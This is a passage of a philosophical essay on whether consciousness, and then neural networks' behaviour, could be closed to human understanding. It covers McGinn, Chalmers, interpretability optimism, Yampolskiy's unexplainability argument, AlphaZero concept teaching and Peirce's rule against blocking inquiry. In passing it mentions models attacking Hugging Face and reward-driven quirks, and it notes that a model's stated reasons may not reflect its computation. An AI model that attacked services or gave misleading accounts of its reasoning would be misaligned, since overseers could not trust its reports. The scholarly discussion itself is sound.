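McGinn also gives an argument about bats, which find their way by echoes. People have no such experiences, so they cannot form a concept of what echolocation is like for a bat. McGinn thinks a theory explaining how a bat's brain produces these experiences would have to use that concept, so people could not understand it. However, a scientist deaf from birth can learn a lot about how hearing works, and it isn't obvious that a theory of an experience is unintelligible to anyone who has not had it. Even if McGinn is right, the argument only shows that people could not understand a general theory that covers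 bats. People do have human experiences, so he needs other reasons to show that they cannot understand how their own brains produce them.

McGinn argues that the senses present things in space, with shapes, sizes and positions. A surgeon who looks at a living brain sees its colour and texture but not what the patient is feeling. Better instruments would reveal smaller things in space, such as cells and molecules. McGinn thinks that nothing of this kind could make clear why there is an experience. He invites readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would do so, and predicts that they will fail.

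In *The Hornswoggle Problem* (1996), Patricia Churchland answers this kind of argument by saying that a failure of imagination is a fact about the person trying to imagine, and depends on how much that person knows. Her examples show that people are bad at judging how hard a question is before they have the answer. Astronomers once regarded an irregularity in Mercury's orbit as a minor problem, but explaining it took Einstein's new theory of gravity. Learning the chemical composition of the stars looked hopeless because nobody could fetch a sample, and in 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never discover it. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from dark lines in its light.

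McGinn would accept part of this. He writes that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and gives this as his reason for examining how the mind forms concepts. But at the crucial step in his argument about perception, he relies on what readers can imagine. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, goes further and says that McGinn's thesis expresses an intuition and is not properly an argument. That seems too harsh on the 1989 paper as a whole, which has premises that others can dispute, but it fairly describes the step about perception.

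McGinn also argues that people cannot infer the property that explains consciousness from what they observe in the brain. He needs this claim because he agrees that scientists often discover things they cannot perceive. In his view, people form concepts of hidden things by extending what they observe. They arrive at molecules, for example, by thinking of ordinary objects and imagining much smaller ones. What they observe in the brain is physical, and other physical properties are enough to explain it. They can explain why one nerve cell sets off another, for instance, without mentioning consciousness. He concludes that researchers who start from physical observations will never have a reason to introduce either consciousness or the property that explains it.

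One objection to this step is that science has introduced concepts, such as the electromagnetic field and curved spacetime, that are not small copies of visible things. McGinn anticipates this and says that even a looser kind of inference would introduce only what the physical data require.

The second objection is that researchers can start from people's reports of their experiences as well as from physical data. In 1802 Thomas Young, reasoning partly from how colours look, proposed that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor, which no one could yet measure. His proposal explains why people can match almost any colour by mixing three lights, and physiologists confirmed it directly in the 1960s.

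McGinn could answer that the three receptors explain which lights look the same but not why they look like anything. He argues that neither the concepts people apply to experience nor those they apply to the brain could explain the link between the two, and that combining them would give only a list of which experiences go with which brain states. This is his best reply, and the example of colour does not refute it. But it restates the conclusion he set out to prove, that no future concept could turn the list into an explanation.

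### The hidden natural property

McGinn's remaining premise is that P exists and is natural. Brain states cause experiences, and he thinks this is unlikely to be a miracle or a brute fact with no explanation. Life once looked equally miraculous and turned out to have a natural basis. He even suspects the theory of consciousness is fairly simple, because consciousness seems to have evolved early and to be widespread among animals. A closed question differs from an intractable one most clearly in that greater human intelligence would not help to answer it, since the obstacle is the kind of concept required.

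He considers this good news, because people who knew that an ordinary explanation existed could stop suspecting that consciousness was supernatural, even if they never found the explanation. Some of his later language is less reassuring. Closer To Truth quotes him in 2000 calling the bond between mind and brain "an ultimate mystery", whereas in the 1989 paper he insists that the mystery is in people, not in the world.

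McGinn needs to show how he can know that an explanation of consciousness exists if nobody can understand it. His main evidence is that other phenomena, such as life, have turned out to have natural explanations. But people know this because they found those explanations, so the record also gives some support to the expectation that they will find this one. McGinn has to accept the record as evidence that an explanation exists but reject it as evidence that people can discover it. This is consistent, but it makes his position depend heavily on his arguments about introspection, perception and inference.

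### Intuition and understanding

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn confuses two senses of "understand". Understanding a subject can mean having an accurate and coherent theory of it, while understanding a theory can mean finding it intuitive. A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, was intuitive but wrong. Quantum mechanics is about as accurate as any theory in physics, and physicists use its equations successfully, though hardly anyone finds it intuitive that a particle can be in two places at once.

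Even if the true theory of consciousness would always seem strange, scientists might still discover it, test it and use it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn concludes from this strangeness that people cannot discover the theory, though his evidence concerns only whether they could ever feel that they understood it. Citing Uriah Kriegel, they add that intuition may be as bad at framing such questions as it is at answering them. Asking how matter gives rise to mind might be like asking how an eternal soul enters a body. If so, the question would have no answer because the question itself is mistaken.

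People can also extend their natural abilities. Boudry (2019), in an article for The Conversation, observes that people cannot detect X-rays or gravitational waves with their unaided senses but can with the right equipment. Writing, mathematics and collaboration extend thought in a similar way. A mathematician can calculate with infinite quantities without being able to picture them, and a research group can produce a result that no single member could check in full.

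This criticism works better against some of McGinn's arguments than others. He calls the link between brain and mind eerie and baffling, which describes how people feel about it. But his argument about inference concerns which concepts people can form, so it applies to accurate theories as well as intuitive ones. A telescope extends perception, but McGinn would say it only reveals more things in space. Mathematics is a bigger problem for his view, because mathematical concepts are not obviously extensions of anything people see or feel.

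McGinn discusses a similar diagnosis but doubts it. The diagnosis is that the link between brain and experience might seem mysterious even to someone who had the explanation, just because people know the brain through perception and experience through introspection, and no single faculty presents both. McGinn thinks people would not remain puzzled if God gave them the explanation. They understand connections between what they see and what they touch well enough, although no single sense presents both.

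His last reply is that people would find his thesis hard to believe even if it were true, because they struggle to accept that their own heads contain a property they can never conceive of. He calls it "deplorably anthropocentric" to assume that reality must fit the human mind. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses closure as absurd, but it doesn't help to show that consciousness is an example of it.

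### Heat and pain

Other philosophers have tried to say what is missing from physical explanations of experience without claiming that it must be missing forever. In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" by comparing two statements: that heat is the motion of molecules, and that pain is the firing of C-fibres. (C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry some pain signals. Philosophers use them to stand for whatever the right brain process turns out to be.)

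Heat is no longer puzzling once people know the physics. McGinn gives the example of gas in a sealed container. The gas presses on the walls because its molecules hit them. If the molecules move 1.41 times as fast, each one hits 1.41 times as hard and 1.41 times as often, so the pressure doubles. The average energy of their motion and the temperature measured from absolute zero also double. Anyone who follows these steps can see why heating the gas raises its pressure. The motion of molecules does everything people expect heat to do, such as melting ice and spreading to cooler objects.

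A similar account explains part of pain. The firing of C-fibres can explain why a person pulls her hand off a stove, complains and avoids the stove afterwards. But pain is also a feeling, and Levine argued that the account doesn't explain why the firing feels painful rather than like a tickle or like nothing. People can set aside the feeling of warmth as an effect on the observer and explain the rest of heat, but they can't do the same with pain because the feeling is what needs explaining.

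Levine concluded that the gap concerns what people can explain and does not show that pain is anything other than a physical process. Because of the gap, people cannot say how much another creature's nervous system could differ from a human's before the creature no longer felt pain. They would need to know which features of the human system matter for the feeling, and they cannot explain that. Levine's argument does not imply that the gap is permanent.

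### Easy and hard problems

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), David Chalmers used the same contrast to divide the problems of consciousness into two kinds. The *easy problems* include how people tell stimuli apart, combine information, focus their attention, control their behaviour and report their own mental states. He called them easy with some irony, since he expected them to take a century or two of difficult work. To solve one, researchers have to find a mechanism that performs the function, so they know roughly what a solution would look like.

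The *hard problem* is to explain why these functions are accompanied by experience. Philosophers contrast a person with a zombie, an imaginary being that does everything a person does but feels nothing. Friedrich Lange described a similar case in the 1870s, while defending du Bois-Reymond. He imagined two worlds with the same people, gestures and history, except that one ran like an automaton and nobody in it felt anything. He said that the same physical formula would describe both worlds.

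Chalmers later argued that no mechanism will be enough to explain experience. Physical theories describe structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes. We can deduce only further facts about structure and dynamics from such descriptions. Facts about experience, he argued, are of a different kind, so we cannot deduce them from a physical theory.

This is close to du Bois-Reymond's claim that motion can only produce motion, but it doesn't depend on nineteenth-century mechanics, since fields and quantum states also have structure and dynamics. The version from 1995 onwards therefore avoids Ostwald's objection, at least if all future physics is of this type. Its most disputed premise is that experience involves more than structure and dynamics. Orange, for instance, is between red and yellow, and some philosophers think a full description of such relations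 between colours would leave nothing out. Chalmers thinks it would leave out what the colours are like.

Chalmers proposes treating experience as something basic that is connected to physical processes by laws that people could discover. He compares this to nineteenth-century physics, where physicists failed to explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms and eventually accepted electric charge and electromagnetic fields as basic. All three thinkers start from much the same gap between physical processes and experience, but du Bois-Reymond told scientists to accept it, McGinn said that a property hidden from human minds closes it, and Chalmers looked for new laws. The gap alone does not favour McGinn's conclusion over the other two.

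### Physicalist replies

Physicalists believe that everything, including experience, is physical. Those who take the gap seriously have to explain why it seems to be there, and they have done so in three main ways.

Churchland thinks the gap reflects the current state of neuroscience. As researchers solve the easy problems, the hard one may shrink or change until it no longer looks like a separate question. She compares belief in a separate hard problem to vitalism, the view that living things need a special force because chemistry could not account for them. Chalmers answers that vitalists doubted whether chemistry could perform certain functions, such as growth and reproduction, and gave up their doubts when biologists discovered how chemistry performed them. He says the question about experience remains even after the functions have been explained. Churchland's position is a prediction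 that nobody can test until the easy problems are much closer to solved.

A second group, including Brian Loar and David Papineau, attributes the gap to how people think about experience. A person can think of pain in scientific terms or by recalling how it feels. These two concepts of pain are so different that nobody can deduce one from the other, even if both refer to the same brain process. If pain is that process, there may be nothing left to explain. Similarly, astronomers needed evidence that the morning star is the evening star, but once they had it, it made no sense to ask why one accompanies the other.

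Chalmers objects that physicalists must also explain why people have these special concepts. If the concepts have a physical explanation, zombies would have them too, so he thinks the concepts could not account for the knowledge of experience that people have and zombies lack. If they have no physical explanation, there is still a gap, now between the physical facts and the concepts. Physicalists reply that this argument assumes zombies are possible in a sense they reject. McGinn's point about an explanation on a plate also applies here, because he expects the true explanation to remove the feeling of mystery, while these physicalists expect the feeling to persist.

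The third reply is that experience does not have the special quality that seems to resist explanation. Dennett defended a view of this kind, which Keith Frankish calls *illusionism*. On this view, the brain represents its own states in a simplified way that makes them seem private and indescribable. Scientists then need to explain why people believe and say that their experiences have this quality, which is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense. If scientists could fully explain the belief without assuming it is true, people would have less reason to trust it. Critics find illusionism incredible because they think a pain that seems to hurt does hurt. Du Bois-Reymond listed feelings of pain and pleasure among the facts that nobody can deny.

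None of these replies has persuaded most of the other side, but each describes a way the question might not be closed. Scientists might find the explanation, people might learn that an identity does not need one, or the question might rest on a mistake. Anyone who claims that consciousness is closed has to rule out all three possibilities, as well as the new laws Chalmers proposes.

### More than a record of failure

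More than 150 years after du Bois-Reymond's lecture, there is no accepted explanation of how the brain produces experience. This is reasonable evidence that the question is difficult, but weaker evidence that it cannot be answered. Most of neuroscience was developed after the lecture, and people would also have failed so far if the answer needed another century of work.

Vlerick and Boudry list three conditions for a question to be cognitively closed. First, the obstacle must be in the inquirer's mind. People cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could any other creature in their position, however clever, so this is not cognitive closure. The same goes for predicting a truly random event. Second, the answer must be out of reach in principle, not just for lack of time, money or interest. Third, the answer must be completely inaccessible. A question is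 not closed if people could state and test a true theory that answers it, even if they never found the theory intuitive.

On the first condition, du Bois-Reymond held that even his all-knowing intelligence could not explain consciousness, so his claim was not about closure. McGinn's claim is about closure, but Vlerick and Boudry say he would have to show that the question is closed to all future science, not only to present research. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science?* that because people can combine instruments, notations, computers and other minds in an open-ended number of ways, those who believe in a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination would bring anyone closer to solving it.

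Meeting this demand would not require checking every combination, because a general proof can cover an unlimited number of cases. Lindemann, for example, could rely on an exact description of all the lengths that can be constructed with a straightedge and compass, and he proved that π was not among them. To show that a question is closed, someone would need a similar description of the concepts that human beings can acquire, with all their tools and institutions, and a reason to think that the answer requires a concept outside that range. The second requirement is awkward because it involves knowing something about an answer that nobody can understand.

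McGinn describes the ways people form concepts about the brain and consciousness, and argues that none of them can explain how the two are connected. The argument's main weakness is its assumption that there are no other ways. Psychologists have no exact account of how people form concepts, and McGinn himself names mathematical concepts as an exception, because they do not seem to depend on perception or introspection. He suggests that a mind that thought about the brain and consciousness as people think about numbers might solve the problem easily.

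He presents this as a mind very different from a human one, perhaps God's. But people already have mathematical concepts, and some are trying to apply them to consciousness. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, for example, identifies consciousness with a mathematical property of how the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. The theory is highly controversial and may well be wrong. To establish closure, McGinn would have to show that every theory of this type must be wrong, or that people could never understand the right one, and his paper shows neither.

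## Whether neural networks could be closed to human understanding

Du Bois-Reymond and McGinn wrote about brains and experience, whereas people who say that no human could ever understand an AI system usually mean that nobody could understand why it produces its outputs. The older arguments support this claim only if their assumptions about brains also hold for neural networks.

### McGinn's premises applied to a network

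McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot understand this property through introspection, perception of the brain or inference. If we replace consciousness with a network's behaviour, we can check his premises one at a time.

The premise that an explanatory property exists becomes easier to accept. McGinn had to infer it from the past success of science. A network, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, is a deterministic function, so the weights and the input fix its output. (Chatbots usually add some randomness when they pick each token, but engineers can record it or switch it off.)

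One premise of McGinn's argument is that people know experience only through introspection and the brain only by observing it. This premise doesn't matter for explaining a neural network's behaviour. Nobody can introspect a network, but nobody needs to, because people can inspect both its output, such as the text of a refusal, and the calculation that has to explain it.

The premise about perception is only partly true of neural networks. Unlike a surgeon looking at a brain, someone with a network's weights can read, copy, alter and rerun all of it. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that features are not visible in the raw numbers. Researchers have to posit them and test for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles, so they rely heavily on inference.

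McGinn's premise about inference assumed that we never need the property that explains consciousness in order to explain physical data. But with a neural network, the behaviour that needs explaining is part of the data. If features let us correctly predict how the output will change, as the Texas features did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they give us the explanation we wanted.

His last premise was that people have no other way to form the concept they need. But he made an exception for mathematical concepts, and a neural network is a mathematical object, so the exception covers the whole network.

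These replies depend on somebody having the weights. Outsiders often don't have them, but that means the answer is withheld from them rather than closed to human understanding. The replies also concern only access, and a mind can have access to something without having the concepts to understand it. A person who has read every activation in a network might be in the position of McGinn's Humean mind, which could measure a gas but never form the concept of a molecule.

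### What the explanatory gap covers

Chalmers's easy problems are about what a system does, not what it feels. Refusing a request about knives, mentioning goblins and attacking Hugging Face are all things a system does, so questions about them are easy in his sense, though they may take years to answer.

This is also true of what models write about themselves. A good enough account of the training and the mechanism would explain why two copies of Claude Opus 4 wrote about consciousness rather than something else, because that is a question about a function. Whether the copies felt anything is a separate question, and the explanatory gap applies to it at least as strongly as it does to people. Levine's point about creatures with unfamiliar nervous systems also applies here, since a network running on chips is very different from a human nervous system.

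Even if a feeling is part of the reason for a model's words, an explanation that traces the arithmetic does not leave out a cause. The arithmetic already determines each output, so a feeling cannot be an extra cause on top of it. The feeling could still be identical to some part of the arithmetic, as physicalists believe pain is identical to some process in the brain, and the explanation would then include it under another description.

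People can be completely uncertain whether a model is conscious and still explain what it does, so uncertainty about its consciousness is not evidence that its behaviour is unexplained.

### Concepts that only a machine has

The more promising argument that neural networks could be closed to human understanding starts from concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two overlapping sets, the concepts that a machine understands and those that a human interpreter understands. Humans may still be able to learn some of the concepts that only the machine has, given effort and a good explanation. The rest are *alien concepts*, which the machine's computation depends on but no human could come to understand. If there are many of them, or if they are important to the computation, research on mechanisms may be severely limited.

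The number of concepts that a machine has and people do not yet have is weak evidence of how many are beyond human understanding. Nobody had the concept of an electromagnetic field in 1800, but students were learning it a century later. Likewise, a count of the features that researchers cannot label would measure what they have not understood so far.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe alien concepts as ones that people effectively cannot translate into human terms. But people may still be able to understand a concept they can't translate. A child learns "red" from examples, for instance, even though nobody can translate it into other words. To show that a concept is alien, researchers would have to rule out learning it through examples, practice or new notation, as well as translating it.

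Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in a model and show, by suppressing it, that the model's refusals depend on it. They collect 10,000 passages that trigger the pattern, and nobody can see what the passages have in common. The pattern would be a good candidate for an alien concept. But the researchers would get the same result if the pattern were a mixture of several ordinary concepts, or if the passages shared a feature that a linguist would later notice. They would need a further argument to show that humans could not understand the pattern.

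Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view Explanatory Optimism, and they state it in two strengths.

- The *Strong Principle* holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that it contains implicit explanatory knowledge and falls within some "explanatory complexity class".
- The *Weak Principle* holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such an intelligence.

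Both principles allow people plenty of time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools. If the strong principle is true, no important question about how a neural network behaves is closed to human understanding.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer these principles as conjectures and say they give no arguments for their truth. They do argue that research on mechanisms depends on the principles, since it is hard to see how the research could proceed if people could not understand most of a model's concepts. But a research programme's need for an assumption is not evidence that the assumption is true. The same applies to Hilbert's conviction that mathematicians can settle every problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a convincing argument against even the weak principle should make researchers reconsider what they work on.

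The principles are also unfinished, because nobody has yet defined an explanatory complexity class. If it meant "the systems humans can understand", the strong principle would be true only by definition. The idea comes from an analogy with computers, which the physicist David Deutsch has also used. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps any general-purpose explainer can understand any other. However, simulating a system is not the same as understanding it. A person could recite a network's multiplications without learning its method.

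The weak principle could be true and still be of little use for safety. If "most" meant 99.9% of a model's responses to a million requests, there would be a thousand responses that nobody could understand, and those might include the dangerous ones.

The strong principle could be false without neural networks being closed to human understanding. Some important part of a network might use familiar concepts at every step and still be too long for anyone to take in. That part would be intractable rather than closed, because a person with a much larger memory could understand it.

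### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people will never be able to understand some decisions of superintelligent systems. This is more definite than the claim that alien concepts may exist. He accepts that simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, are fully explainable.

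He calls a decision *unexplainable* if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and *incomprehensible* if no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it. Because the definitions set the standard at "100%" and "completely", a decision can meet both even if people can understand an approximate explanation of it, or most of an accurate one.

In his main example, a network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a mortgage. Listing all hundred facts and all the weights would help nobody. Naming only the two most important would be simple but, he says, inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

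Whether the facts left out of a short explanation could have changed the decision depends on the case. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system adds up a contribution from each of 100 facts about a loan applicant and approves the loan if the total is above zero. Late payments contribute −40, low income contributes −25, and each of the other 98 facts can contribute anything from −0.5 to +0.5. Those 98 facts can add at most +49, so the total cannot rise above −16. Late payments and low income therefore guarantee a refusal, and a short explanation that cites only those two facts is entirely accurate about why the applicant was refused rather than approved. It only fails to account for the exact total. If each of the other 98 facts could contribute up to +1, the total could reach +33, and the short explanation would not be enough.

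A real network combines its inputs in more complicated ways, but engineers can ask the same question about it by holding two facts fixed and varying the others. They may find that no short explanation works. Yampolskiy does not apply this test. He starts from the premise that no explanation is both complete and simple and concludes that no simple explanation is accurate, but an incomplete explanation can still be accurate.

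He supports the conclusion with the counting argument about compression, but that argument does not show that a particular decision lacks a short description. It also matters only to someone who wants to recover every detail of the model from the explanation.

Another argument uses Gödel's theorem. Yampolskiy treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But anyone can prove that a particular network gives a particular answer to a particular input by running it. What may lack a proof is that the answer was correct, which is a different matter. He describes an ideal explanation as a proof of correctness, and gives the example of a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. This tells us why the move was good.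 The program might have chosen it for another reason, such as its resemblance to a move that had won before. (The example also goes against his claim that no non-trivial explanation is both accurate and understandable, since a chess player could follow the 12 moves.)

His argument about intelligence comes nearer to closure in the strict sense. Adults give small children simplified or false answers because the children couldn't follow the true ones, and he expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be larger. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach, because nobody has scored that high. But an IQ score compares a person with other people and doesn't measure how difficult a concept is, so there is no way to tell which concepts would require 250.

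He also points out that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. But people have long used writing to get around that limit, and he is describing how a superintelligence would look to people without such aids. He grants that humans and superintelligent systems may in theory belong to the same class of computer, given unlimited time. If so, the barrier he describes is mostly a lack of time and memory, and the questions behind it are intractable.

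When people need a guarantee, Yampolskiy is right that there is a "huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". An explanation that covers nearly everything a system does may be good enough to tell a customer why the system refused a loan, but it cannot show that the system will never do something catastrophic, because the explanation might leave out the behaviour that causes the catastrophe.

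### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn a concept that only a machine has. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from Google DeepMind extracted concepts from the network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

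*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint of the study, describes the method. The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, then searched for a direction in the network's activations that separated the two lines. A direction is a list of numbers v, and it separates the lines if v·z is higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one, where z is the list of activations at some point in a line. In a toy network with three activations, the preferred line might have activations (5, 2, 7) and the rejected line (3, 2, 8). The direction (1, 0, 0) separates them because it gives scores of 5 and 3, while (0, 0, 1) fails because it gives 7 and 8. The real search favoured directions that used few of the activations.

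A direction found in this way might be an accident of the chosen positions, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that a second AI system could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second compared the concepts with human games and kept only those containing information that the games lacked.

The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied puzzles alongside the moves AlphaZero would play, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody defined the concepts for them in words. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points, although they did not learn one of the concepts.

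These gains are less precise than they look. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles over three stages, or 12 to 16 per stage if the stages were equally long. A gain of 42 points on 12 puzzles is five more correct answers, while a gain of 6 points on 16 puzzles is one. A player with a 40% chance of solving each of 16 puzzles will usually solve between four and eight, so one extra correct answer could easily be luck, though five would be harder to attribute to it. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all four players' scores would rise about one time in 16.

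The researchers taught all four players, so the study had no comparison group to show how much the players would have improved just from practising on unusual puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

The study is useful as a proof of concept. It probably provides one good example of humans learning something that only a machine had known, which is enough to refute some people's assumption that such knowledge must be beyond humans. It is much weaker evidence that AlphaZero has no alien concepts, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed a test of teachability. The 97.6% of directions that were discarded do not show that most of AlphaZero's concepts are alien either, since many of them may not have been concepts at all.

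People can get better at solving chess puzzles without being able to explain the moves. The grandmasters may have gained a better intuition but no theory, the reverse of what physicists have in quantum mechanics. Someone who wanted to know why AlphaZero plays a certain move would still need the theory.

An earlier study suggests that the overlap between human and machine concepts may already be large. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a human. Perhaps the game itself makes these concepts useful to any player. Learning from human writing is an additional reason for language models to share concepts with people. But the researchers looked for concepts that humans already had, so they could not tell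 how many others AlphaZero was using.

### Falling behind

Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that understanding of AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. This gap can grow without limit even if no question about the systems is closed to human understanding.

Suppose that AI systems produce 100 puzzling behaviours in the first year and that the number doubles each year. Researchers explain 50 in the first year, taking them in order, and their output grows by half each year. After five years they have explained about 660 of 3,100 behaviours, or 21%. After ten years they have explained about 5,700 of 102,300, or less than 6%. Yet they eventually explain every behaviour. They finish those from the first five years during the ninth year, and those from the first ten during the eighteenth.

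The figures are invented, and nobody has a good measure of how much people understand about a model, but the example shows why the distinction matters in practice. More research will not answer a question that is closed to human understanding, whereas researchers who are behind could catch up with more staff or better tools, and developers could help by releasing new systems more slowly.

The difference may not be much comfort to someone who has to decide about a system now. In the invented example, some explanations take more than seven years, by which time the company may have replaced the model several times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that unless people make an effort to learn from machines, people will end up living in a world built on knowledge that no human has. This could happen even if humans were capable of understanding every piece of that knowledge.

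### Explanations that leave the network shut

People can sometimes explain a decision before anyone has worked out the mechanism behind it. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever imagine a woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what the number means, why it means that, and how it follows from other things the system took into account.

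The bank shows Lucie a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons. It tells her that training adjusted the weights until the scores matched those that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. It also lets her watch her own data, a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, pass through the layers to produce her score of 550. None of this explains why she got 550 in particular. When she points to one neuron and asks what its output shows about her, the bank replies that a single neuron's output means nothing by itself.

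Lucie's puzzlement resembles the explanatory gap. She cannot see how a lot of arithmetic amounts to a statement about whether she is likely to repay a loan. Cappelen and Dever's answer is *externalism*, the view that what a system's states mean depends on things outside it. A fuel gauge's needle, for example, indicates how much petrol is left because of how it is connected to the tank, and nobody could discover this by examining the needle alone. Similarly, the score of 550 is about credit risk because of the history that links SmartCredit's outputs to people's credit records. On this view, we can explain what Lucie's score means without finding that meaning in any neuron, and our failure to find it there is not mysterious.

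Externalism answers Lucie's first two questions better than her third. It explains why 550 is a judgement of her credit, but not why she got 550 rather than 700. She asks whether the reason was her low income, her late card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank says the calculation is too long and complicated for a human to understand.

The bank could answer much of this question without understanding the calculation. It could run SmartCredit again without the late payments in Lucie's data, then again without the Twitter accounts. If the score rose to 700 without the late payments and stayed at 550 without the Twitter accounts, the late payments would explain why she scored 550 rather than 700. At a thousand runs per second, changing each of the 100,000 numbers once would take less than two minutes. Changing every pair would take about 58 days, so the method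 becomes slow when the score depends on a combination of facts, but the bank could start with the three things Lucie mentioned.

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers defend a more general version of this approach. They argue that people cannot inspect one another's neurons, yet explain each other's behaviour well enough to live together. People ask for reasons, change the assumptions and check whether the answers stay consistent, and Chater and Myers propose treating AI systems the same way. They admit that a model's stated reasons may have no reliable connection to the computation behind its answer, though they note that people also invent reasons after the fact. They also admit that a capable system could pass every check and still be unreliable, and that safety and debugging still require work on the system's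 internals.

The bank learns what Lucie's score depends on by changing her data and rerunning SmartCredit. Asking a model to justify its output provides a different kind of evidence, because the justification is more output, which may also need explaining.

An alien concept could therefore put only part of an explanation out of reach. Suppose SmartCredit did rely on a pattern in Lucie's data that no human could understand. Part of the mechanism would be closed to the bank, but it could still find out whether her late payments made the difference, and it might learn from the records of old cases how the system came to penalise them. Even if the bank is right that no human could understand the calculation, that is no reason to skip these checks.

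## Mystery as a shield against inquiry and blame

The bank told Lucie that no human could understand how SmartCredit calculated her score. If she believes this, she may stop asking why she got 550. If a regulator believes it, the bank may escape criticism for a refusal that it could have checked. Stopping inquiry and protecting someone from blame are separate charges that need different evidence, though critics of such talk often make them together.

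Critics who say that a claim of mystery stops inquiry should be able to name a question that people dropped, or never asked, because of it. Those who say that it shields someone from blame should be able to name that person or company and what they would otherwise have to answer for. Each effect can occur without the other. Du Bois-Reymond told scientists to give up on explaining consciousness, but he wasn't shielding anyone, since there was no one to blame. A company could also claim ignorance in public to avoid blame while its engineers kept investigating in private.

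### Peirce's rule

The American philosopher Charles Peirce set down the rule "Do not block the way of inquiry" in about 1899. He saw no harm in trying out any theory, as long as people held it in a way that let the investigation continue. But he could not forgive a philosophy that blocks further progress towards the truth. He thought people do this when they claim absolute certainty, treat a law as final, declare that something can never be known, or call it basic and without explanation.

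Peirce used history to argue against the claim that something can never be known. His example was Comte's mistake about the chemistry of the stars. UNLV's *Auguste Comte portrait* quotes Comte as ruling out any study of it "by any means whatsoever". Comte had good reason to doubt the means he knew, but his claim also covered means that nobody had invented yet. Peirce thought it more hazardous to predict permanent ignorance than to fly over the Arctic in a balloon, as Salomon Andrée tried to do in 1897, dying in the attempt.

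The history is less decisive than Peirce suggests. A discovery can refute a prediction that something will never be known, but there is never a point at which such a prediction has come true. Any list of famous cases will therefore consist mostly of failed predictions.

His argument against calling a fact inexplicable is a matter of logic.

1. Nobody can observe that a fact has no explanation, so anyone who believes this must have inferred it.
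2. The only inference that could lead there is *retroduction*, in which we adopt a hypothesis because it would explain what we have observed.
3. The hypothesis that a fact is inexplicable does not explain the fact.
4. So nothing could justify the hypothesis.

*C.S. Peirce* (1998), a paper on Peirce's theory of inquiry, uses this passage as a motto. Peirce had made much the same argument three decades before the passage, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, where he concluded that supposing a fact absolutely inexplicable is "never allowable".

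"Never" is too strong, because the second step overlooks other ways to reach the conclusion. Physicists generally hold that nothing determines the moment at which a particular radioactive atom decays. They accept this as part of a theory that predicts a great deal else, for example that half of any large sample will decay in a fixed time, however old the atoms are. A mathematical proof, like Lindemann's, can also show that a search is hopeless. But Peirce was right to put the burden of proof on whoever says that a fact has no explanation, or that nobody will find one. That person needs a proof or a theory that is successful in other ways.

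Peirce did not object to admissions of ignorance. He wrote that if philosophers had meant only that they could not tell "up to date" how one thing acts on another, he would have applauded their moderation and good logic. Under his rule, a developer may say "we do not yet know why the model did this", but needs an argument to say "nobody can ever know".

### Mysterious answers

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce also suggested that people believe in mysteries too readily because they mistake their own unclear thinking for a quality of the thing itself. If someone later presents the same idea to them clearly, they don't recognise it, because the feeling of unintelligibility has gone.

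Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued in his 2007 essay *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* that if something feels mysterious, this is a fact about our state of knowledge and not about the thing. The same event can be mysterious to one person and familiar to another. For example, ChatGPT's goblins baffled users when OpenAI's staff had already compared the reward scores.

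Yudkowsky's main example is vitalism. Vitalists could have appealed to their special force, or *élan vital*, whatever living matter did. He lists four signs of a mysterious answer:

- it ends people's curiosity without changing what they expect to happen;
- it names a force or substance with no working parts to examine;
- the people who offer it are proud that ordinary science cannot cope;
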